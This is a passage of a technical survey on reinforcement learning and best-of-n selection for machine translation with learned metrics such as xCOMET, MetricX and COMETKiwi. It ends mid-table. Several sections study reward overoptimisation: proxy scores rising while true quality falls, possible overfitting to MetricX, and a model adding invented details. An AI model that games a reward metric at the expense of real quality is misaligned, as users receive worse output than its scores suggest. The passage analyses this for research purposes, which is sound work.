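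Using only the model's own samples almost removed the conflict. The team drew 50 candidates per sentence and varied the quality of those chosen as preferred and rejected translations. The best results came from preferred translations that scored about 5% above the model's normal output and rejected ones about 10% below it. Larger gaps gave worse results, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' experiment with damaged text. Developers therefore shouldn't simply pair the best sample with the worst.

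This comparison included no human evaluation, so the lower chrF could mean worse translations or merely freer ones. Xu and colleagues' human ratings don't settle this, because they cover Chinese-to-English translation and the conflict appeared only in translation from English.

### Using all the samples

A single pair still ignores most of the candidates. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, train on all of them by making the model's log-probabilities follow the metric's scores. For $k$ candidates with log-probabilities $z_i$ and scores $q_i$, they minimise the negative Pearson correlation

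$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{z_i-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group. They also add the fine-tuning loss on the best candidate. The factor with $q_i$ is the same as GRPO's advantage. In the four-translation example, the correlation is −0.51, because the model gives its lowest probability to the best translation. Unlike CPO, this loss takes into account how much better one candidate is than another.

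They compared it with SFT and CPO on the same data, which consisted of 16 translations by GPT-4o-mini for each of about 2,000 sentences per direction. KIWI-XXL scored the candidates. These are the average xCOMET scores for translation from English into nine languages, using Tower, a family of translation models:

| Training | Tower-7B | Tower-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned model | 85.5 | 86.7 |
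| SFT on the best sample | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| CPO on the best and worst samples | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| Correlation loss on all 16 samples | 88.0 | 89.3 |

GPT-4o-mini itself scored 85.3, so a stronger teacher can't explain these gains. A separate test varied the number of samples per sentence. CPO stopped improving beyond 8, while the correlation loss kept improving. More samples widen the gap between the best and worst, which may make the pair less useful for CPO.

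Training with the correlation loss also kept more of the benefit of run-time selection. The trained model's beam search output scored about as high on COMET as the best of 100 samples. When native speakers compared 200 of its English-to-Chinese translations with those of the official Tower-Mistral-7B model, they preferred the trained model's in 106 cases and the official model's in 32. The average rating rose from 4.77 to 5.49 out of 6. This is good evidence of better translations, but again there was no human comparison with SFT or CPO. The main automatic scores all come from the COMET family, so they don't show whether word overlap fell as it did in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments.

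Another way to use more samples is to form several pairs. *M²PO* (2025) extends CPO this way, with pairs from a fixed set of ranked candidates. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, used an online version for Alibaba's entry to this year's WMT competition. The current model generates 8 candidates, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, scores each from 0 to 100. The program pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, to form four pairs. Training requires a larger gap in probability between the two candidates in a pair when their scores differ more.

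This stage raised average translation quality from 4.23 to 4.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of translations scoring at least 4 rose from 74.8% to 89.4%. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gave these ratings, so some of the gain may reflect its particular preferences. The model's score for following style and terminology instructions, which the reward didn't cover, rose only from 4.08 to 4.13. Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the best candidates alone, so their result doesn't show how much the rejected ones added.

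## Rewards for individual errors, from xCOMET to TranslateGemma

The methods described so far mostly give each translation a single score, even though errors usually affect only a few words. The German sentence "Die Bank schließt heute um vier" means that the bank closes today at four, but "Bank" can also mean a bench. Suppose a weak model writes "The bench close today at four". "Bench" has the wrong meaning, "close" is ungrammatical, and the other four words are fine. If the score is below average, REINFORCE with a baseline makes all six words less probable. Training can separate "bench" from the harmless words only by averaging over many translations with and without it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse in longer texts, where a single score covers more words.

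PPO's critic is meant to solve this problem, but Ahmadian and colleagues got their best results when they relied least on its predictions. A metric that marks individual errors can provide the missing information directly.

### From marked errors to token rewards

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses rewards from xCOMET, which marks error spans as minor, major or critical. (Miguel Moura Ramos also led the 2023 experiments with COMET-QE.) After the policy generates a complete translation, xCOMET marks the errors. The program converts each severity into a number and assigns it to every word in the span. If the policy's vocabulary splits a word into several tokens, each token gets the word's reward, so it doesn't matter that xCOMET splits words differently.

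The team's preferred scale gives 8 points for a correct word, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. If xCOMET marks "bench" as a major error and "close" as a minor one, the six words of the example get 8, 2, 4, 8, 8 and 8. A sentence-level reward based on the same marks would give the whole translation a single average score of 6.3.

The choice of scale matters a great deal. These are results for NLLB-1.3B on the IWSLT English-to-French test set, with PPO as the training algorithm:

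| Scale | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | – | – | 86.01 | 74.41 |
| Errors and non-errors only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 | 74.23 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 | 74.33 |
| Reversed MQM weights | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 | 70.45 |
| Preferred scale | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 | 75.58 |
| Preferred scale, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 | 74.39 |

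Only one of the five scales improved on supervised fine-tuning by either metric. Ramos and colleagues conclude that rewards should change gradually between severities, because abrupt jumps destabilise training. In their preferred scale, the reward for a critical error is 7 points lower than for a correct word, and the reward for a minor error is 4 points lower. Under the MQM weights, which come from human evaluation, the penalty for a critical error is 25 times that for a minor one, and training with them did not improve on supervised fine-tuning.

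Positive rewards could also encourage padding, since every extra token adds to the total. A perfect six-word translation earns 48 points, and a seventh word without an error brings it to 56. The MQM weights have the opposite problem, because an empty translation has no marked words and gets the maximum total of 0. Ramos and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping reduces the effect of length.

### One score per sentence or one per token

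For the main comparison, the team trained NLLB and two language models, TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran PPO with xCOMET's ordinary sentence score, with a sentence score calculated from the marked errors, and with the token rewards. The last two use the same marks, so the difference between them comes from how the program distributes the reward. These are the results on the WMT24 English-to-German test set:

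| Model and training | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, supervised | 37.92 | 65.20 | 61.41 |
| NLLB, sentence reward from error marks | 37.14 | 65.40 | 60.40 |
| NLLB, token rewards | 39.42 | 66.43 | 62.29 |
| Tower, supervised | 45.14 | 72.18 | 69.18 |
| Tower, sentence reward from error marks | 45.58 | 72.41 | 70.55 |
| Tower, token rewards | 46.92 | 74.66 | 71.80 |
| Gemma, supervised | 35.19 | 69.86 | 66.13 |
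| Gemma, sentence reward from error marks | 35.98 | 70.39 | 67.20 |
| Gemma, token rewards | 36.90 | 71.12 | 68.00 |

Token rewards did better on every metric with all three models. COMET-22 is closely related to xCOMET, but BLEU and BLEURT are not, and they also improved.

The team also tried BLEU as a token reward, crediting each token according to its effect on the BLEU score of the unfinished translation. With Tower, this gave a COMET-22 score of 72.22, barely above supervised fine-tuning, compared with 74.66 for xCOMET. Training on xCOMET also gave a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU (46.92 against 46.13). When the reward was a single sentence score, xCOMET's lead over BLEU on COMET-22 was much smaller, at 72.73 to 72.26. Most of xCOMET's advantage therefore appeared only when training used its error marks token by token. However, xCOMET took about 0.08 seconds per token, nearly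 400 times as long as BLEU.

On the IWSLT English-to-French data, every run with token rewards from xCOMET lowered chrF from 67.6 to about 60, even when it raised BLEU. This is unusual because the two metrics compare a translation with the same reference and usually move together. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training favoured token-level features over character-level accuracy. However, chrF fell by about the same amount under all five scales and hardly changed on the WMT data, so a difference in how the team scored these runs could also explain the drop.

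### What human raters and the training curves add

Two professional translators rated 200 English-to-German translations by NLLB from the WMT18 test set, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| PPO, sentence reward | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| PPO, token rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

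Both translators preferred PPO to supervised fine-tuning, but they did not agree that token rewards were better than a sentence score. Training with token rewards had given clearly higher automatic scores on this test set, by 1.1 points of COMET-22 and 2.3 points of COMETKiwi-23, but those gains apparently didn't correspond to a visible improvement.

A second evaluation used longer texts from WMT24, translated by Tower. Token rewards averaged 82.6, a lead of 2.3 points. The advantage was greatest for long texts, as expected from the credit problem. But the team sampled equal numbers of texts from each length range, so the average probably overstates the benefit for a service that mostly translates short sentences.

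CPO received the lowest human ratings, but the comparison may have been unfair to it. Ramos and colleagues built its preference pairs by comparing the model's outputs with human translations, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found that human translations in the candidate pool can harm CPO.

Token rewards also made training steadier. With NLLB, the average reward rose consistently on both datasets under token-level training but was less stable under sentence-level training. Steadier training makes a run easier to manage, but a rising reward isn't evidence of better translations, since the reward also rose in He and colleagues' runs that collapsed.

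### REINFORCE against PPO

To find out whether PPO's critic and clipping help in translation, Ramos and colleagues compared PPO with REINFORCE on the IWSLT English-to-French data:

| Algorithm and reward | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, sentence reward | 45.70 | 86.11 | 74.43 |
| PPO, sentence reward | 45.68 | 86.03 | 74.45 |
| REINFORCE, token rewards | 46.07 | 86.24 | 74.98 |
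| PPO, token rewards | 46.58 | 87.17 | 75.58 |

They conclude that PPO is better overall and attribute this to its clipping and KL control. However, the two algorithms were nearly equal on these metrics with the sentence reward, and PPO was clearly better only with token rewards.

This may be because the two methods treat later errors differently. In the team's token-level version of REINFORCE, each token's update depends only on its own reward. PPO's advantages also include the rewards that follow, so PPO can penalise a word that is acceptable in itself but leads to an error later in the sentence. The critic may also learn more easily from a reward at every token than from a single reward at the end.

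*QE-EBM* (Yoo and Lee, 2024) provides a second comparison of PPO and REINFORCE, using the multilingual model mBART with COMETKiwi as a sentence-level reward. Each figure is an average over three runs. PPO scored higher on German (25.41 BLEU against 24.45 for REINFORCE) and lower on Marathi (4.77 against 5.86). Averaged over four languages, the difference was only 0.06 BLEU and 0.06 COMET. Together with the IWSLT results, this suggests that PPO's added complexity makes little difference when each translation gets one score.

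### How TranslateGemma combines five rewards

Google used token rewards in TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models released in January 2026. The models have 4, 12 or 27 billion parameters and start from Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose open model. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training them with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

The supervised stage already relies on a learned metric. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 128 translations of each source text, and MetricX-24-QE selected the best, which amounts to QE fine-tuning with a stronger teacher. To avoid generating 128 translations of texts where selection would help little, the team first translated each candidate text twice, once by greedy search and once by sampling, and kept the texts where the sampled translation improved most on the greedy one. The training data also included human translations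 for languages with little data, and 30% of it was general instruction data, to preserve the model's other abilities.

The reinforcement learning stage combined five rewards:

- MetricX-24-XXL-QE, which scores the whole translation without a reference. The program subtracts its penalty from 5, so higher is better.
- A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that marks errors. The team had trained it on MQM annotations from 2020 to 2023.
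- chrF, measured against the translations that Gemini had generated.
- A prompted language model that marks wording a native speaker would not use.
- A general reward model for abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

MetricX has to score many languages that have no MQM annotations. As *MetricX-24* (2024) explains, the metric's developers mixed a small share of DA ratings into the final stage of training, because training on MQM scores alone seemed to make the metric lose some of its ability to score other languages.

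The program gives every token the reward for the whole translation, then adds the rewards for individual tokens and normalises the result over the batch. Suppose a batch contains only two translations of the German example, "The bench close today at four" and "The bank closes today at four". MetricX gives them penalties of 3 and 0.5, so their sentence rewards are 2 and 4.5. The error-marking model subtracts 5 for "bench" and 1 for "close". This example omits the remaining three rewards.

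| Words | Sentence reward | Token reward | Sum | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bench" | 2 | −5 | −3 | −2.64 |
| "close" | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.80 |
| Other four words of the first translation | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.34 |
| All six words of the second translation | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | +0.80 |

With the sentence reward alone, every word of the first translation would have an advantage of −1 and every word of the second +1. Adding the token rewards concentrates the penalty on "bench". The correct words in the first translation still lose a little probability because it is the weaker translation.

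### How much each stage contributed

On 55 language pairs from English, the complete training improved all three sizes:

| Size | MetricX-24, Gemma 3 | MetricX-24, TranslateGemma | COMET-22, Gemma 3 | COMET-22, TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 4.04 | 3.09 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| 12B | 4.86 | 3.60 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 4B | 6.97 | 5.32 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

Lower is better for MetricX. It selected the training data and also served as a reward, so COMET-22 is the more independent measure.

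*TranslateGemma Technical Report* gives no separate results for the two stages. The best available evidence comes from a close forerunner, also built on Gemma 3 27B, which Google entered in the 2025 WMT competition. Finkelstein, Kovacs and colleagues (2025), in *Google Translate’s Research Submission to WMT2025*, measured it after each stage on 11 languages:

| Stage | MetricX-24 | COMET-22 | chrF |
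|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.08 | 82.7 | 41.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.86 | 84.4 | 44.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.40 | 83.7 | 37.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved all three metrics. Reinforcement learning produced the larger gain on MetricX, which was part of its reward, but lowered the other two, leaving chrF well below the original model's score. TranslateGemma later added chrF to the rewards, possibly in response, but the forerunner's results don't measure the effect of that change.

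The lower chrF partly reflects freer translation. Finkelstein and colleagues found that the model wrote more natural German and sometimes added explanations, such as the full names of UCL and LSE. They considered most of these additions useful, but some were wrong or invented. They couldn't rule out overfitting to MetricX, although they saw no outputs that obviously exploited it.

They also compared this model with a more literal version, trained with a reference-based MetricX and a different error-marking model. Gemini preferred the freer model overall when comparing translations side by side, but when marking errors under MQM, it penalized the freer model more, at 15.5 against 11.4 for the literal one. WMT's human raters placed the freer model in the top three groups for 8 of 14 language pairs, but they didn't rate the supervised model, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning raised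 or lowered their ratings.

### The human evaluation of TranslateGemma

Professional translators marked errors in the outputs of the two larger TranslateGemma models and the original 27B Gemma. These are the MQM penalties, where lower is better:

| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | Change at 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | −1.7 | 15.8 |
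| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 4.6 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 8.4 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 | 8.5 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 | 11.4 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | +1.8 | 15.7 |

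At 27 billion parameters, TranslateGemma beat Gemma 3 on seven language pairs and roughly matched it on the two into German. It did worse from Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names, though it made fewer errors of other kinds. The average penalty over the ten pairs fell by 9%, from 6.4 to 5.9. MetricX had shown a 24% reduction on a different test set.

The 12B model did much worse with human raters than with MetricX. Google emphasised in its release announcement, *TranslateGemma*, that this model beats the 27B Gemma on MetricX, but translators gave it a higher penalty on seven of the ten language pairs. For English to Serbian, its MetricX score was much better than Gemma's (2.68 compared with 3.75), while the translators gave it 15.8 penalty points and Gemma 10.4. The two evaluations used different texts, which may explain part of the reversal. But a developer who chose the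 smaller model for its MetricX score would probably get worse translations in most of these languages.

### SSR-Zero: the model judges itself

*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) changes the source of the reward by using a single model to both translate and grade. Qwen2.5-7B generates 16 translations of each sentence, scores each from 0 to 100, and learns from these scores through GRPO. The model is prompted to give a zero if the translation is in the wrong language or contains irrelevant text. Training used 13,130 English and Chinese sentences without reference translations and took about 17 hours on eight GPUs.

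The main results are averages of COMETKiwi-XXL and xCOMET-XXL:

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.97 | 75.29 |
| Frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 86.75 | 83.96 |
| The model's own current scores | 87.37 | 86.39 |
| COMETKiwi | 87.90 | 86.75 |
| Own scores and COMET | 88.00 | 87.19 |

The model in training was a better judge than a frozen copy of its starting version, which suggests that learning to translate also improved its grading. COMETKiwi was slightly better still, though it had an advantage because a larger version of the same metric made up half of the evaluation. Yang and colleagues also report a run with COMET as the only external reward, but all its scores are identical to those they list for Gemini 1.5 Pro, probably because of a copying error.

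Much of the improvement over the original model came from training it to respond to the task properly. Showing the original model one example translation raised its xCOMET score from 79.5 to 89.4 for Chinese to English, while SSR-Zero reached 92.6. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen is a fairer comparison. Two bilingual annotators rated SSR-Zero above that model, by 85.7 to 82.9 into Chinese and 91.1 to 89.7 into English. Self-judging therefore seems to work when the model already handles both languages well, but it could reinforce the model's errors.

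### PEGRL: learning from corrections

A sentence-level reward is more informative when the translations being compared differ in only a few words. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) creates such comparisons through post-editing. The model writes 8 drafts of a translation and then 8 corrected versions of each draft. GRPO compares each corrected version with the others from the same draft. The reward for a draft is the average score of its corrected versions, so the model learns to write drafts that it can correct well.

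This makes 72 outputs per sentence (8 drafts and 64 corrections), and the team also gave ordinary GRPO 72 samples. For English to Finnish on WMT24, Qwen3-8B's results were:

| Training | chrF++ | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.86 | 51.92 | 58.15 |
| GRPO | 47.45 | 62.16 | 69.79 |
| PEGRL | 49.02 | 67.90 | 76.49 |

The reward combined COMETKiwi and chrF++, so xCOMET is the only one of the three metrics that the team didn't optimise directly. GPT-5.2 preferred PEGRL's translation in 627 of 998 cases and GRPO's in 361. From Chinese to English, where a much smaller Qwen model already performed better, the result was a close 517 to 468.

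When translating, PEGRL also makes a second pass to correct its draft, which makes it slower than a single-pass system. The second pass doesn't account for the whole gain, however. In a smaller experiment, Shen and colleagues evaluated only the uncorrected drafts, and these still scored higher than GRPO's translations.

### QE-EBM: sending gradients through the metric

Reinforcement learning uses only the score that a metric returns. But COMETKiwi is a neural network, so its gradient can also be computed, which shows how the score would change with small changes to the input. In QE-EBM, Yoo and Lee pass this gradient back to the translation model, which gives every token its own direction for improvement.

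Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so Yoo and Lee use a standard approximation called the straight-through estimator. COMETKiwi scores the word the model chose, but the backward calculation treats that choice as if it were the model's full set of word probabilities. In the example, the gradient could raise the probability of "bank" even though the sampled translation contained "bench". The training objective combines the negative COMETKiwi score with the ordinary supervised loss. One version also keeps training COMETKiwi to score human translations above the model's latest outputs.

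The largest improvement was for English to Mongolian, where this updated version raised BLEU from 4.16 to 6.64 and COMET from 70.80 to 75.85. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less clear. These are averages over German, Chinese, Bengali and Marathi:

| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 14.11 | 68.31 | 70.02 |
| REINFORCE | 13.88 | 67.49 | 69.16 |
| PPO | 13.94 | 66.81 | 69.10 |
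| QE-EBM, fixed metric | 13.81 | 67.45 | 69.56 |
| QE-EBM, updated metric | 14.36 | 67.94 | 70.23 |
| QE-EBM, updated metric and selected data | 14.47 | 69.97 | 70.76 |

The last row uses COMETKiwi to filter the translated pairs and matches each batch with similar untranslated sentences. The REINFORCE and PPO rows use neither step. Without these steps, QE-EBM with a fixed metric did about as well as REINFORCE, so access to the gradients alone helped little. Updating the metric helped more, but the model still scored below the supervised model on COMETKiwi, the metric it was optimising.

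The method also needs memory for the gradients of both networks, and the metric must use the same vocabulary as the translation model, which rules out many combinations of current language models and metrics.

### No test against RAFT or best-of-n

None of these studies compared its method with RAFT or best-of-n selection at equal compute. TranslateGemma used best-of-128 to prepare its training data, but its developers didn't test to what extent additional selection could have replaced reinforcement learning. Ramos and colleagues included CPO, which, like RAFT, learns from ranked samples, but they didn't include a model trained only on the best samples.

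Shen and colleagues came closest to a suitable design because they fixed the number of samples at 72 per sentence. A RAFT run could have trained on the best of those 72, and the original Qwen model could have generated 72 candidates at run time and returned the best. Equal sample counts would still not guarantee equal compute, since post-editing requires the model to read the source and a draft before it writes. The results support token rewards over sentence rewards for PPO, especially on long texts, but they don't show whether either is worth the compute compared with selecting good samples.

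## What happens to best-of-n selection as n grows

Generating more candidates is the simplest way to use more computing time on a translation, but a larger pool is also more likely to contain a bad candidate that the metric scores too highly. Quality may therefore rise with n at first and then fall. Finding the turning point with human raters would take many judgements, since neighbouring values of n give similar quality.

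### An experiment with a known true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the measurement affordable by using a reward model instead of people. They treated the score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model for a proxy's score, with either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

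With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The starting policy has a reward of 0, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ by method and proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it accurately predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

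The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ as an illustration. The peak is at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 candidates under the usual formula:

| n | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
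| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Sixteen candidates achieve 90% of the maximum, and 60,000 do about as well as 4. If $\beta$ were twice as large, the peak would be half as high and come at about 6 candidates. In the experiment, $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy reward models grew, so larger ones tolerated more optimisation. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because with fewer the proxies were barely better than chance.

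The gold score is also a model's output and can be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned the correct answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment shows how a small reward model's errors grow relative to a larger one, but human ratings could peak at a different n.

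### PPO and best-of-n at equal KL divergence

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Its gold score then declined more gradually after the peak. At twice the distance $d$ where each method peaks, the best-of-n formula gives a reward of 0, while the PPO formula gives 61% of its maximum.

The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. PPO's gold score was initially lower than best-of-n's but reached a higher peak. Best-of-n would therefore look better at a small, fixed KL divergence, but PPO would look better if each method were judged by its best result.

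KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods because it also counts changes that have no effect on quality. Suppose a model chooses between "begin" and "start" with equal probability at ten places in a text, and training makes it always write "begin". Each choice adds $\log 2=0.69$ to the KL divergence, for a total of 6.9. That is more than the 5.9 for best-of-1,000, although the text is no better or worse. A well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little to the KL divergence.

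Best-of-n selects among outputs of the original policy, so its KL divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each update from a policy that has already changed, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. In this experiment the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on PPO's settings.

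### Why more candidates can make the output worse

Random errors in the reward don't by themselves explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in the true reward, so the true reward keeps rising with n. As with the candidates in RAFT, the gain grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$, the rate that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives for normally distributed rewards.

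Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Scores for correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-2 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 59%. But incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by 17 to 1 among those scoring above 4, so best-of-n with a very large n almost always returns an incorrect answer.

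### When best-of-n is the best possible method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better target policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the limit is

$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term accounts for the risk of not finding a good output. The coverage coefficient $C$ is how many times more probable an output is under the target policy than under the starting policy, averaged over the target policy's outputs. In the four-translation example, a target that always returns D has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.1 = 10. The second term accounts for the risk of choosing an overrated output, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward on samples from the starting policy.

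A reward model with a small average error can still mislead best-of-n selection when n is large. Suppose the model is exact except for one output in 10,000, which it overrates by a full point. Then $\varepsilon=0.01$, and with $C=10$ the expression reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about 159 candidates. The chance that a pool contains an overrated output is only 1.6% with 159 candidates but 63% with 10,000.

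Even with the ideal n, the loss from best-of-n can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n matches that rate if no output is vastly more probable under the target policy than under the starting one. Tasks with right-or-wrong answers can satisfy this condition, but it is less realistic for long open-ended texts.

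Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, assigns each output a weight of

$$w(y)=\max\left(0,\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the average weight 1. The system then samples outputs in proportion to their weights. With $\beta=0.1$, this returns translation D 26% of the time in the running example, compared with 36% under a KL penalty of the same weight. The probabilities depend on $\beta$ and not on n, so a larger pool doesn't increase the pressure towards overrated outputs.

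Huang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. They tuned $\beta$ but fixed n at 8,192, which puts best-of-n at a disadvantage. A smaller n might have avoided much of the loss with the weak reward model.

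Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring win rate, the probability that an output beats a random sample from the starting policy, instead of average reward. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But win rate counts a slightly worse translation and a dangerous mistranslation equally, so average quality seems the better criterion for medical or legal texts.

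Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n fails when $n$ is too large, and they propose returning a random candidate from the top $1/M$ instead of the highest-scoring one. With $n=1{,}000$ and $M=50$, the system picks randomly from the top 20. If one output in 10,000 is overrated, such outputs make up at most about 0.5% of the top fiftieth of all outputs, so the system would rarely return one however large $n$ becomes.

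### More preference data allows more optimisation

The best n also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and evaluated best-of-n up to 8,192.

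The highest gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, though $\log M$ did almost as well at 99.0%. The same pattern appeared when an approximation of the exact KL-penalised optimum replaced best-of-n.

Their theory limits the gain in true reward to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data term's limit by only 24%. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, further optimisation can't raise the limit. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about $\log n-1$, so the useful n should grow roughly as a power of the number of comparisons. If the same holds for translation metrics, languages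 with few human ratings support smaller pools.

### Reranking with large language models

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested pools of 1 to 1,024 candidates on WMT24 data, whereas the earlier T5 experiments always used 100. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and COMETKiwi-22 as the selector. On six well-resourced language pairs, scores on the neural metrics kept improving up to 1,024 candidates, but BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 and then declined slightly.

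Four bilingual annotators also rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments for each model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human reference translations averaged 73.5.

| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

With 1,024 candidates, the 7B model matched a single translation from the 32B model, and the 14B model matched one from the 72B model. The 3B model beat single translations from the 7B and 14B models but not from the two largest. Best-of-n selection can therefore let a small model match one a few times larger, but not one of any size.

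These gains are large partly because the baseline is a random sample at a temperature of 1.0 rather than a greedy or beam search translation, so even moderately good selection removes many poor samples. In the human evaluation by Fernandes and colleagues, reranking with COMET-QE was worse than beam search. That result is compatible with the gains over a single sample, which don't show how much reranking improves on a well-configured system. The annotators who rated these gains also saw no translations from intermediate pool sizes, so their ratings can't show whether quality peaked before 1,024.

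Most of the improvement comes from the first few candidates. In English-to-Chinese translation, the 14B model's xCOMET score rose from 76.4 for one sample to 79.1 for the best of 8 and 80.1 for the best of 1,024, so the first seven extra candidates brought 72% of the gain.

Tan and colleagues also trained two of the models with GRPO, following a published method that uses a larger COMETKiwi as the reward. This allows a rare direct comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-n on the same models:

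| English to Chinese | BLEU | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
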